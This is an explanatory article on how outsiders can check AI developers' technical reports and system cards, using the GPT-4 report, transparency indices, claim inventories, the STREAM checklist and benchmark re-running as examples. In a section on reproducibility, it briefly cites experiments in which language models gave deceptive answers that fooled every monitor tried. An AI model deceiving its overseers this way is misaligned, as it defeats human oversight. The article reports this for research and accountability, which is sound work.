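# How outsiders can check AI technical reports that withhold architecture, data and methods

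## What the reports leave out and why scientists objected

An AI technical report is a paper in which a developer describes one of its own models, usually without peer review. The best-known cover large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They give scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and the developer's conclusions about safety. Many come with a system card, a companion document on what the released model can do, how the developer tested it for dangers and which safeguards it added. Before 2023, these reports usually also explained how the developer built the model. Most leading developers have since withheld that information, so outsiders must judge the results without it.

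The turning point was OpenAI's report on GPT-4 in March 2023, which runs to 98 pages but discloses very little about how the model was made. OpenAI said that GPT-4 is a transformer, the usual design for language models, and that it learned by predicting the next piece of text in a document. It declined to disclose anything more about the architecture, including the model's size, or anything about the hardware, training compute, "dataset construction, training method, or similar". OpenAI gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

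OpenAI followed the refusal with a promise, and *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (Schmidt, 2023) quotes both. OpenAI said it was "committed to independent auditing of our technologies", that the system card described some first steps, and that it planned to show further technical details to additional third parties. As OpenAI worded it, their job would be to advise the company on how to weigh competition and safety against scientific value, which is narrower than checking whether the reported results are right.

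### How a developer makes a model

The importance of each withheld item is easier to judge once readers know where it fits in the process of building a model. OpenAI's earlier paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, the model from which ChatGPT descends, gives nearly all the details that the GPT-4 report omits.

A language model is a very large calculation that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a short word or a fragment of one. The outcome depends on the model's parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that the model acquires in training. The architecture is the arrangement of the calculation: how many layers it has, how wide they are, how they connect. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers, and Brown and colleagues listed the same figures for seven smaller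 models that they trained for comparison. (In some other designs only part of the parameters does any work on a given token, so that such a model has two sizes, a total and an "active" one.)

Most of the learning happens in pretraining. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens this way. "Dataset construction" in OpenAI's list means choosing and cleaning the training text. GPT-3's main source was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which the team filtered from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes.

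| Source of GPT-3's training text | Size in tokens | Share of the training mix |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 60% |
| WebText2 (pages collected by following links) | 19 billion | 22% |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 8% |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 8% |
| English Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% |

Each source's share of the training mix is not proportional to its size, because the team sampled more often from the sources it thought were better. The team trained the model on the Wikipedia text 3.4 times over, but on less than half of the filtered Common Crawl.

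Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Brown and colleagues explained how to work it out. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, and the step that corrects the parameters costs about twice as much again, which makes six operations per parameter per token. The rest is multiplication:

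6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Anyone can repeat this calculation for GPT-3, but a reader has neither of the two inputs for GPT-4. The remaining item, hardware, means the chips used for the training run. GPT-3 was trained on V100 processors in a cluster that Microsoft provided.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does little else. Post-training trains it to answer questions and decline some of them. A common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the ones they preferred. "Training method" in OpenAI's list is broad enough to cover both pretraining and post-training. During training, the developer saves copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints, and picks one for release.

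The developer of an open-weights model publishes its parameters, and anyone with enough hardware can run it. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI keeps GPT-4's weights on computers it controls and sells access through an interface (API) that accepts and returns text. With this black-box access, customers cannot look inside the model, and the developer can add hidden instructions or filters around it or replace it with a newer version.

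OpenAI's disclosure about GPT-3 was still incomplete. It did not publish the model's weights, and Brown and colleagues described Books1 and Books2 only as "two internet-based books corpora", so nobody could have assembled the same training set from their paper. But the paper gave enough detail for informed criticism. The team reported, for instance, that a bug had spoiled its attempt to remove benchmark questions from the training text, and that retraining would have cost too much. It also left out four language-modelling tests based on Wikipedia because the answers were in the training data. Readers who know that the training data included Wikipedia can see why the team dropped those tests, and can ask whether other tests have the same problem.

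### The objections, and OpenAI's defence

Ben Schmidt, then vice president of information design at the software company Nomic AI, was among the first to point out the sentence about withheld details. On the day of the release, he wrote that OpenAI was "disclosing *nothing* about the contents of their training set". The company's name made its secrecy easy to criticize. Fortune (2023) recalled that Elon Musk, one of the founders, had said he chose the name for a laboratory that would publish all its research.

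Schmidt also argued that people need to know what a model was trained on to decide where it should not be used. The purpose of training data is to shape a model's output, and research on datasets had repeatedly found harmful patterns passing from the data into the output. As an example, he told The Verge, in Vincent's interview piece *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, that he would not trust a self-driving car that had never trained in snow.

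Schmidt also had reason to doubt that OpenAI had chosen its data well. For GPT-2, the model before GPT-3, the company had selected web pages by counting upvotes on the discussion site Reddit, and for GPT-3 it used that collection as the standard for filtering Common Crawl. Schmidt's company had just mapped a public re-creation of the Reddit-based collection, and he reported that awful material was very easy to find in it. Neither he nor his readers could tell whether OpenAI had removed such material from its own version. Schmidt could still criticise the selection method for the older models, because OpenAI had published enough of it for other people to imitate. He could not do the same for GPT-4, because OpenAI had not disclosed how it chose the data.

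William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI and creator of the programming tool PyTorch Lightning, was more concerned with the form of the document. He told VentureBeat that a company may keep its methods secret, and that many of the people complaining were competitors who wanted to copy the model. He saw no harm in a firm announcing that its product is ten times faster, since everyone is skeptical of such claims. OpenAI, however, had published something that looked like an academic paper but gave readers no way to validate the comparison. "But when you try to masquerade as research, that's the problem," he said. He thought earlier releases had not been fully replicable either, but that a competent team that knew the ingredients could reproduce the results, as Anthropic had done with many of OpenAI's. He suspected that GPT-4 used an unpublished variant of RLHF, though he admitted that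 the difference might be in the data. He also feared that start-ups without roots in academia would learn from this precedent that they need not explain their work, and that researchers who found a fault in such a model could not propose a fix.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, answered the day after the release that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to develop and that many other companies wanted to do the same. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but he expected that to change as models became able to do great harm. When Vincent asked why OpenAI had abandoned its earlier practice, Sutskever replied, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that open-sourcing AI made no sense if it was going to become extremely powerful, and that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years.

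The argument that open-sourcing models is dangerous does not fully justify what the GPT-4 report left out. Critics had mostly asked for a description of the data and the method, and a company can name its data sources without giving anyone a working copy of the model. Sutskever partly answered this by saying that training data "is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters. But that is again an argument about competition, and the argument about danger does not obviously apply to a parameter count.

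Schmidt suspected that OpenAI also hid the training data to make it harder for the owners of copyrighted text to sue. Sutskever did not reply when The Verge asked whether he could state definitively that the data contained no pirated material. His silence proves nothing about the data, but only OpenAI could have settled the question.

The two sides disagreed less about outside scrutiny than their tone suggested. Sutskever agreed that letting more people study the models had merit, and said that OpenAI gave certain academic and research institutions access for that purpose. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details but objected to a company making that decision for itself. She wanted independent third parties to have a larger role.

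OpenAI's leaders later disagreed about openness. In a Reddit question-and-answer session in early 2025, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "we have been on the wrong side of history here" and that the company needed a different open-source strategy. VICE also quoted him as saying that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that the matter was not the company's highest priority.

### Why a claim that only its author can test is a problem

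The complaint fits four norms that the American sociologist Robert K. Merton described in 1942. Scientists hold one another to these norms, whether or not they always live up to them. The norm he called communism means that findings belong to the whole community and that a scientist should not keep them secret. Disinterestedness means that scientific institutions should keep private gain from influencing results. Organised scepticism means that the community withholds belief from a claim until it has tested it. The fourth norm, universalism, matters most for technical reports.

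Universalism is the rule that scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria, regardless of the nationality, rank or fame of the person making it. The criteria must be fixed before the result is known, because otherwise a judge can choose the ones that suit a friend. Anyone must also be able to apply them. If only the person making a claim can run the test, everyone else has to take that person's word for the outcome, and the criterion is no longer impersonal.

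If OpenAI and an unknown start-up published the same 98-page report under their own names, and neither let anyone else test its model, many readers would believe only OpenAI. They might be right to, but the evidence is the same, so only the name could explain the difference. A reader who rejected OpenAI's report because the company has something to sell would also be judging by the name. When nobody else can run the tests, trust and distrust both rest on reputation, which universalism rules out as a ground for accepting or rejecting a claim.

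Science relies on trust, but also on outsiders being able to check the work. Hardly anyone who believes in the Higgs boson could operate the collider that produced it. However, two separate teams found the particle with two separate detectors, and physicists outside either team could read in detail how each had done it. A good scientific reputation is worth something because other people have had the chance to show that the claims were wrong, so a developer whose claims nobody can test cannot earn one, however honest it is.

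This also explains why Falcon could accept the secrecy and still object to the report. A company that keeps its methods secret violates Merton's norm of communism, but companies never promised to follow it, and patents and trade secrets are ordinary in commerce. Universalism applies when the company asks others to believe its results. Falcon slightly overstated his case when he said there was "no way to validate" the benchmark scores. OpenAI sold access to GPT-4, so outsiders could question the model and grade its answers themselves. They had no comparable way to check statements about what the training data contained or how OpenAI had tested the model before release.

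The promise of auditing conflicts with the other half of the norm, which concerns who does the checking. If the developer chooses the auditor, readers have to trust that choice as well as the auditor's competence. Such an audit is better than none, but it doesn't make the criteria impersonal.

### How much developers disclose

The complaints of March 2023 concerned one report. The best measure of disclosure across the industry is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard that researchers at Stanford and other American universities have issued three times. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other products are built on. The team draws up 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the developer discloses the amount of compute used in the final training run, and gives a company one point for each indicator it satisfies.

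| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Lowest | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) | 12 (Amazon) | original 100 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | above 14 | same 100 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 (IBM) | 14 (xAI and Midjourney) | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

The last column shows why the averages should not be read as a simple rise and fall. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) made several criteria stricter. A company used to earn a point for almost any description of what its model could do, but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. An evaluation counts as reproducible only if the developer has published the code and prompts. A company that had changed nothing since 2024 could therefore have lost points.

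The rise from 2023 to 2024 needs similar caution. The indicators stayed the same, but the team searched for public information itself in 2023 and asked companies to submit reports in 2024. Companies then disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The share of approached companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. For the six companies that did not take part but were still scored, including Anthropic and xAI, the team gathered the information itself, with an AI agent as a second searcher.

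Still, part of the decline is real. Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they once shared. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute (6 × 10²³ FLOP), energy use and carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these, yet it was still one of the three highest scorers. Meta's score fell 29 points between the two editions and OpenAI's fell 14. Among the six companies in all three editions, these two went from the top to the bottom. It is hard to say how much of each loss comes from the stricter criteria. It is much safer to conclude that disclosure was low in 2025 than that it fell by 17 points.

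Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives a company as much credit for disclosing its organisation chart as for disclosing the size of its training set, so the total score matters less to anyone checking a technical report than where the points are missing. Companies did worst on the 34 indicators for what goes into a model, above all data and compute, with an average of 9.2 points. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned three or fewer, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Companies also disclosed little about who uses their models after release, for what, and with what effect on the economy. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, scored nothing in the category for basic facts about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Large parts of the industry now leave out more or less the same items that OpenAI listed in its one sentence of March 2023.

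Most companies publish many evaluations, but Wan and colleagues found that outsiders could do little with the results because the companies often didn't describe their methods in enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None of the thirteen companies, including IBM, adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions in its benchmarks.

DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers, scored only 32 and 26 even though they let anyone download their models. The three highest-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues concluded that scores mostly reflect how much priority a company gives to transparency. IBM's score of 95 shows that a commercial developer can answer nearly all the questions, although IBM is under less pressure than OpenAI to stay ahead of rivals at the frontier.

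The December 2025 edition is the latest the project lists. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published Wan and colleagues' paper in 2026. The scores describe the flagship models of May 2025, which most leading companies have since replaced.

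## Sorting a report's claims by what it would take to check them

The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades companies. Someone judging a single report needs to assess each claim separately, because the same page may contain one claim that any customer can test in an afternoon and another that nobody outside the company can test. The first step is to list the report's claims and write beside each one what a checker would need.

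Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, counted about 476,000 words in 22 model and system cards. They also noticed that developers who report the same benchmark may have used different subsets of its questions, different tools or different amounts of reasoning, so a benchmark's name and a percentage are not enough to identify a claim. Section headings are little help in finding the claims. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found 947 different section titles in the documentation of five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. 97 of those titles were for usage information alone.

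### Saving a copy first

Before listing a report's claims, a reader should save the file and record the date and its hash. A hash is a short string that a program computes from the file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters a single character.

Developers do revise their documents without announcing the changes. The best evidence concerns safety frameworks, in which companies commit to how they will test for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of these frameworks from twelve developers and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. Zhu then checked whether the developers' own accounts of their revisions disclosed each substantive change. The accounts did not identify both the change and its direction in 64 per cent of cases, and in 30 per cent they did not even name the commitment or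 the group it belonged to. Three quarters of the changes traced from an older version weakened or removed a commitment. Developers left 70 per cent of weakenings out of their accounts, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. AI models did the first coding and all the repeat coding, Zhu personally adjudicated 244 of the 710 rows, and no second person coded any. A simpler finding depends much less on judgement. In nine cases, a company published changed text at the same web address or under the same version label without a new identifier, so two people could hold different documents with the same name.

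Zhu left out system cards and model cards because they describe a model at one moment, so the 64 per cent figure does not estimate how often technical reports change. Mamirov and colleagues complain of the opposite problem, that developers update a model without updating its documentation, but they don't count cases. A dated copy is useful either way because it records both the wording and the version of the model it described.

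### Listing the claims

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form for this list, called a claim inventory. Under the proposal, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would require authors to fill in the form for every safety claim in a paper and state how widely they will disclose the evidence. An outside reader can fill in the same form for a report that was published without one.

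The form lists the artefacts a checker would need for each claim: prompts, code, scoring rules, data and the exact model version. It also records the claim's scope, meaning which version the developer tested, in what environment, and with which filters or tools around it. Scope can change what a score means. Testing a version trained to refuse less indicates what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, while the same test on the version sold to customers indicates how well those safeguards work.

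The inventory should separate descriptive claims from normative ones. "The model scores 86 per cent on this benchmark" is descriptive, and a reader can settle it by repeating the test. "The model is safe enough to release" is normative, because it combines a result with a judgement about how much danger is too much. Repeating the test cannot settle that judgement, but a reader can ask whether the developer fixed its threshold before seeing the result, as Merton's universalism requires. Vishwarupe and colleagues classify a claim by its use, so a percentage becomes part of a normative claim when the abstract, conclusion or policy discussion uses it to argue for release, to place the model above or below a danger threshold, or to call the safeguards adequate.

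They distinguish five types of safety claim:

| Type | Example | What a checker needs | What is usually missing, in their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test | Prompts, grading protocol, scoring rules, model version | Prompts, instructions to graders, reason for the threshold |
| Alignment reduction | RLHF cuts toxic outputs by 80% against the base model | Training settings, the reward model that scored answers in training, evaluation code, base checkpoint | Reward model and evaluation code |
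| Red-team summary | Outside testers who attacked the model found that it gave no help with weapons of mass destruction above the threshold | Test protocol, threshold and its rationale, scope of the test set | Protocol and rationale |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round its safeguards) | Jailbreaks, the written principles used in training, scoring rules, checkpoint | Jailbreaks and scoring rules |
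| Risk-card summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, testers' qualifications, scoring criteria | A clear method and any tester from outside the company |

Three of the five examples are percentages, which under the paper's own rule are descriptive until someone draws a safety conclusion from them. It is better to enter such a claim twice, once as the number and once as the conclusion, because the number may be right even if the conclusion is wrong.

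### Are the most consequential claims the least reproducible?

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that in most of machine learning, more consequential claims carry a stronger expectation that others can rerun the test, but that in AI safety the reverse is true. They rate five kinds of claim to show this. Results on ImageNet, an old image-recognition test, have low to moderate consequence and high reproducibility. Benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, are moderate in both. Consequence then rises from safety evaluations to red-team summaries to conclusions about systemic risk, while reproducibility falls from "low" to "near zero".

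The authors assigned the ratings by their own judgement, rather than by sampling reports, grading each claim for consequence and counting the artefacts that the developer had published. They cite the transparency index, but it scores companies rather than individual claims. They also cite experiments in which models gave deceptive answers that fooled every monitor the experimenters tried. Those experiments give reason to doubt that the tests measure the right thing, which is a separate question from whether outsiders can rerun them. Their other evidence is a single telling case, Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Outsiders could not reproduce the main safety claims, even though Anthropic had published a risk assessment and the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model.

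So the argument is asserted more than measured. It is still plausible, because publishing a test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon may be dangerous, while publishing a set of school mathematics problems is not. If that danger is the main cause of the pattern, though, some of the pattern is justified. To test the argument properly, one group of people would rate how consequential each claim in a set of reports is, and another group, without seeing those ratings, would count the artefacts available for each claim.

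### Four ways to check a claim

A reader also needs to know who could do the checking. This second sorting depends on what the checker must have in hand.

Outsiders can check a few claims without any information about the model. OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, some of them with formally verified proofs. A computer program can check every step of a formal proof, and anyone can run the program. The result doesn't depend on who found the proof, what model they used or what data went into the model. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the theorem in the manuscript, and a valid proof doesn't show how many attempts failed or how much mathematicians helped. Where a manuscript has no formal proof, mathematicians must read the argument themselves, but they don't need the model for that either.

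Other claims concern how a released model responds to questions. Any customer can test these through the API if the questions and scoring rules are public and the developer still offers the same version.

Checking a third group of claims requires things the developer keeps to itself, such as a pre-release version of the model or a private set of test questions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely includes enough detail about a test's exact conditions, whether its conclusions generalise, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. They conclude that these claims need independent auditors with access to confidential material.

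Claims about training are even harder to check. They cover what was in the data, how much compute the developer used and what the developer knew before the run finished. Access to the finished model gives at best indirect evidence about these claims. To confirm them, a checker needs the developer's records or enough detail to repeat the training.

### The GPT-4 report, claim by claim

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains claims of the last three kinds.

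| Claim | Form | Route | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, around the 90th percentile | Descriptive | API for the score, public exam statistics for the rank | Questions, prompts, essay graders, distribution of human scores |
| 86.4% on MMLU | Descriptive | Non-public model; API as a substitute | Pretrained model, prompts |
| 82% less tendency than GPT-3.5 to answer disallowed requests | Descriptive, but normative if used to call the safeguards adequate | Non-public test material | Requests, rule for counting an answer, both model versions |
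| Final loss predicted from runs with at most 1/10,000 of the compute | Descriptive | Training | Results and compute of the small runs, test text, a dated prediction |

The exam result contains several claims. OpenAI took the exams from publicly available materials and tested the post-trained model, the kind it sold, so a customer could run a similar test. The percentile depends on which human test-takers the model is compared with, and a later re-analysis disputed the bar exam rank. OpenAI also wrote that it had not trained the model specifically for the exams and that a minority of the questions had appeared in the training data. It scored each exam with and without those questions and reported the lower result. This was sensible, but only someone with the training data can confirm that OpenAI found all the questions that had appeared in it.

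The benchmark scores are harder to check than they look, because OpenAI ran these tests on the pretrained model, while customers were using the post-trained one. OpenAI reported that the two did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. That makes the API model a reasonable substitute for the pretrained model on MMLU, though readers have to take OpenAI's word that the two are equivalent. The score of 92 per cent on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has an asterisk because OpenAI had included part of the benchmark's training set in GPT-4's pretraining data. Those questions are separate from the test questions but are practice for them. OpenAI also found that parts of another benchmark, BIG-bench, had accidentally been included in the training data, and it left that result out. Outsiders could not have confirmed through the API that the training data included parts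 of either benchmark.

For the 82 per cent reduction, OpenAI printed a few partly redacted example requests. A checker would need the whole set and the rule for deciding when a model has "responded". It would also help to know who or what graded the responses, because OpenAI had used GPT-4 itself during training to reward refusals, and a similar grader might favour the same behaviour. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73 per cent of the time on RealToxicityPrompts, against 6.48 per cent for GPT-3.5. That dataset is public, so a customer with access to both models could attempt the comparison.

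Neither figure shows that GPT-4 was safe enough to release. OpenAI wrote that its measures made bad behaviour harder to bring out but that "doing so is still possible". The company evidently judged the remaining risk acceptable, but it did not argue for that judgement in the body of the report. An unwritten claim is easy to overlook, so a reader's inventory should record this one as a normative claim with no stated threshold.

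The prediction of final loss is the most technical of the four claims. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text: it is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. OpenAI trained small models by the same method, measured their losses and fitted an equation to them:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is the training compute, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove. Once a, b and c are known from the small runs, anyone can put in a larger C and calculate the expected loss. OpenAI said it predicted GPT-4's loss this way shortly after training began, without using partial results, and that the prediction was very accurate. An outsider cannot repeat any step, because OpenAI didn't publish the three fitted values, its graph shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and the test text was its own internal code.

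OpenAI made a similar prediction for HumanEval, a public set of programming problems, and said it had registered its forecasts before training ended. It divided most of the problems into six groups by difficulty, plotted the results for one group, and reported that its predictions for the others were almost as accurate, except on the easiest problems, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. If OpenAI had published the forecasts when it made them, readers could at least have confirmed that they came before the results.

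This example is a poor fit for the pattern that Vishwarupe and colleagues describe. The loss prediction is the hardest of the four claims to check, yet it matters less for public safety than the claim about disallowed requests. Commercial secrecy can make a claim impossible to reproduce whether or not the claim concerns danger.

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, the transparency index's scoring sheet for GPT-4, has a fuller inventory of what OpenAI disclosed, with a source and a reason for each item. The scorers gave OpenAI a point for describing in the system card how it curated its data, but no point for data augmentation (adding artificial text, for example), citing OpenAI's sentence about withheld details.

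### A peer review after publication

Gallifant, Fiske and colleagues (2024) reviewed the GPT-4 report without a request from OpenAI. Their *Peer review of GPT-4 technical report and systems card* appeared in *PLOS Digital Health* ten months after the model's release. The thirteen reviewers, who included specialists in medicine, computing and ethics, followed established guidelines for peer review and paid particular attention to uses in health care. They credited OpenAI with a real commitment to transparency in the system card. However, they found that outsiders had only restricted access to information about the training data and that OpenAI had not given adequate estimates of confidence and uncertainty. They also found unresolved concerns about privacy and intellectual property.

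Readers can easily confirm the complaint about uncertainty from the benchmark table, which gives an MMLU score of 86.4 per cent with no margin of error. No reviewer could resolve the complaint about training data. A journal referee can hold up a paper until its authors supply what is missing, but OpenAI had already published the report and released the model. Gallifant and colleagues called the report a step towards open discussion and asked for wider reviews across disciplines, especially for high-risk uses.

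### A checklist for reading safety tests

Their review covered the whole report. The STREAM standard is a more exact tool for individual tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew it up in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. They wrote it for benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but most of its 28 criteria make sense for any benchmark.

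| Category | Criteria | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger in question, the scores that would rule it in or out, a sample question |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number and type of questions, origin of the marking scheme, agreement between graders |
| Elicitation | 3 | Exact model version, active safeguards, effort made to get the model's best performance |
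| Model performance | 3 | Typical scores, uncertainty, number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How human experts did on the same test, or another comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, forecasts, time allowed before release, disagreements |

One of the standard's model answers shows how a test can help rule a danger "in or out". An imaginary developer declares in advance that a score below 60 per cent on a multiple-choice laboratory test will count as strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. Science undergraduates score 60 per cent, and picking the right answer is easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that scores lower would probably fail at the real work too. A score above 60 per cent proves much less and means only that more testing is needed. Without a threshold declared in advance, a reader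 can't tell how a score of, say, 65 per cent should count.

A developer earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies and nothing otherwise. Only information in the report counts, even if the benchmark's original paper contains the rest. A developer may leave out hazardous details without losing points if it shares them with an independent body that vouches for them in the report. McCaslin and colleagues stress that the score measures only reporting. A badly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes it fully, since readers then have enough information to recognize the bad design. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guide, similarly advises evaluators to state what the evaluation is for and to document the metrics, datasets and procedure.

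*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria compared, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were at least partly met by at least one, and seven were met by none. Individual tests met fewer criteria, even counting those met only in part. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. In the o3 report, a test on laboratory protocols met 11 of 20, and a set of long questions on biological threats met 8 of 22.

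All three assessors had helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledged that other people might score some items differently. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalizing them. They had chosen reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so the rest of the industry would probably have scored lower. Developers have since replaced all three models, and the scores don't apply to current reports.

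The missing details could change a reader's conclusion. In the o3 report, OpenAI gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59 per cent, on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which made the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. Someone reading only the report would have thought that o3 was no better than o1 at virology, although OpenAI had mentioned the answer format and SecureBio published its recommendation only later.

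Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see little more than steady improvement. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. These showed that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than Gemini had. Anthropic described a private 33-question test on biological weapons but published none of the questions, so readers could not tell whether it required reasoning or only the recall of facts.

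None of the three companies fully described how it tried to elicit the model's abilities, so a low score might mean that the model lacked the ability or that the testers had not tried hard enough to bring it out. None of them specified what combination of results would have changed its conclusion about the model's capabilities, either. Anthropic came closest by giving thresholds for individual tests, but it didn't explain how many of them, or which ones, the model would have had to cross.

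## Re-running the reported benchmark results

An outsider who re-runs a public benchmark can get a different score from the reported one even if the developer reported its result accurately. The outsider may have tested a different version of the model or prompted it differently, or the gap may be due to chance. Outsiders should therefore decide before the run which conditions to hold fixed, and work out how large a gap chance alone could produce.

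### Setting up the run

Checkers first need to establish which version of a reported score they are testing. OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026 and revised several scores in the announcement within hours. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. Astra's reported hallucination rate changed from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back to 4.2. The reported score for the older GPT-5.6 Sol on a version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, rose from 5.5 to 11.5 per cent. OpenAI then explained that the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy. Anyone trying to reproduce it through the API would therefore have failed, even if they had run the test correctly.

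With the number and its date written down, the checker fixes six things:

1. **Model version.** Use the dated identifier, such as gpt-4-0613. A developer can move a general name like "GPT-4" to a newer model.
2. **Prompts.** Copy the exact wording, including any standing instructions and worked examples.
3. **Harness.** Record which tools the model has, what it remembers between steps, and what happens when the conversation grows too long.
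4. **Reasoning effort.** Many models have a setting for how much work they do before answering. Record it along with the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token.
5. **Attempts.** Record how many tries the model gets at each question and how they combine into one score. A model that solves a problem on 30 per cent of its tries will solve it at least once in four independent tries with a probability of 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent.
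6. **Scoring.** Decide what counts as an answer and who or what grades it.

Then the checker runs the test, saves every output, computes the sampling error and compares the score with the reported one. If the report leaves out one of the six settings, the checker should run the test with each plausible option and publish the full range of scores.

Epoch AI, a research institute that runs several benchmarks, is a good example. It publishes its task code, uses the same settings for all models and runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. For most of its benchmarks, readers can open a log of each run to see every answer and how the software scored it. These logs can help readers spot misleading scores caused by the scoring rules. Random guessing on GPQA Diamond would score 25 per cent, but Epoch AI recorded 15 per cent for the open model Yi-34B-Chat because answers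 in the wrong format score zero.

### How much difference chance can make

Suppose a model answers 24 of 50 problems correctly, which is 48 per cent. The standard error measures how far such a score typically strays from the model's true success rate. For a proportion p on n questions with one attempt each, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.48 × 0.52 / 50) ≈ 0.07

or about 7 percentage points. The true rate lies within two standard errors of the score about 95 per cent of the time, so here it could be anywhere from 34 to 62 per cent. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. On 10,000 questions the same score would have a standard error of half a point.

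The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For two scores near 48 per cent on 50 problems each, it is 10 points, so a score of 40 would be consistent with a reported 48.

This formula treats the 50 problems as a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, but a re-run uses the same 50. If the model always solves the same 24 and always fails the rest, every re-run will give exactly 48 per cent. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on the noise between re-runs, and a checker who has the resources should run the benchmark several times and measure the spread. Sixteen runs would give a precise score on these 50 problems, but they would not reduce the uncertainty about how the model would do on other similar problems.

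OpenAI's revisions in September show that a few answers can change a benchmark score by several points. The announcement first gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 87.8 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI runs, then lowered it to 78 and later raised it to 83. According to Epoch AI, the tier contains 43 problems, two of which are public, which leaves 41 for testing. Scores of 36, 32 and 34 out of 41 match the three percentages, so the revisions probably removed four correct answers and then restored two. At 34 out of 41, the standard error is about 6 points. Astra's 97.6 per cent corresponds to 40 out of 41.

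Outsiders cannot do this calculation for some claims. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that Astra's system card does not give the number of questions in OpenAI's internal hallucination test.

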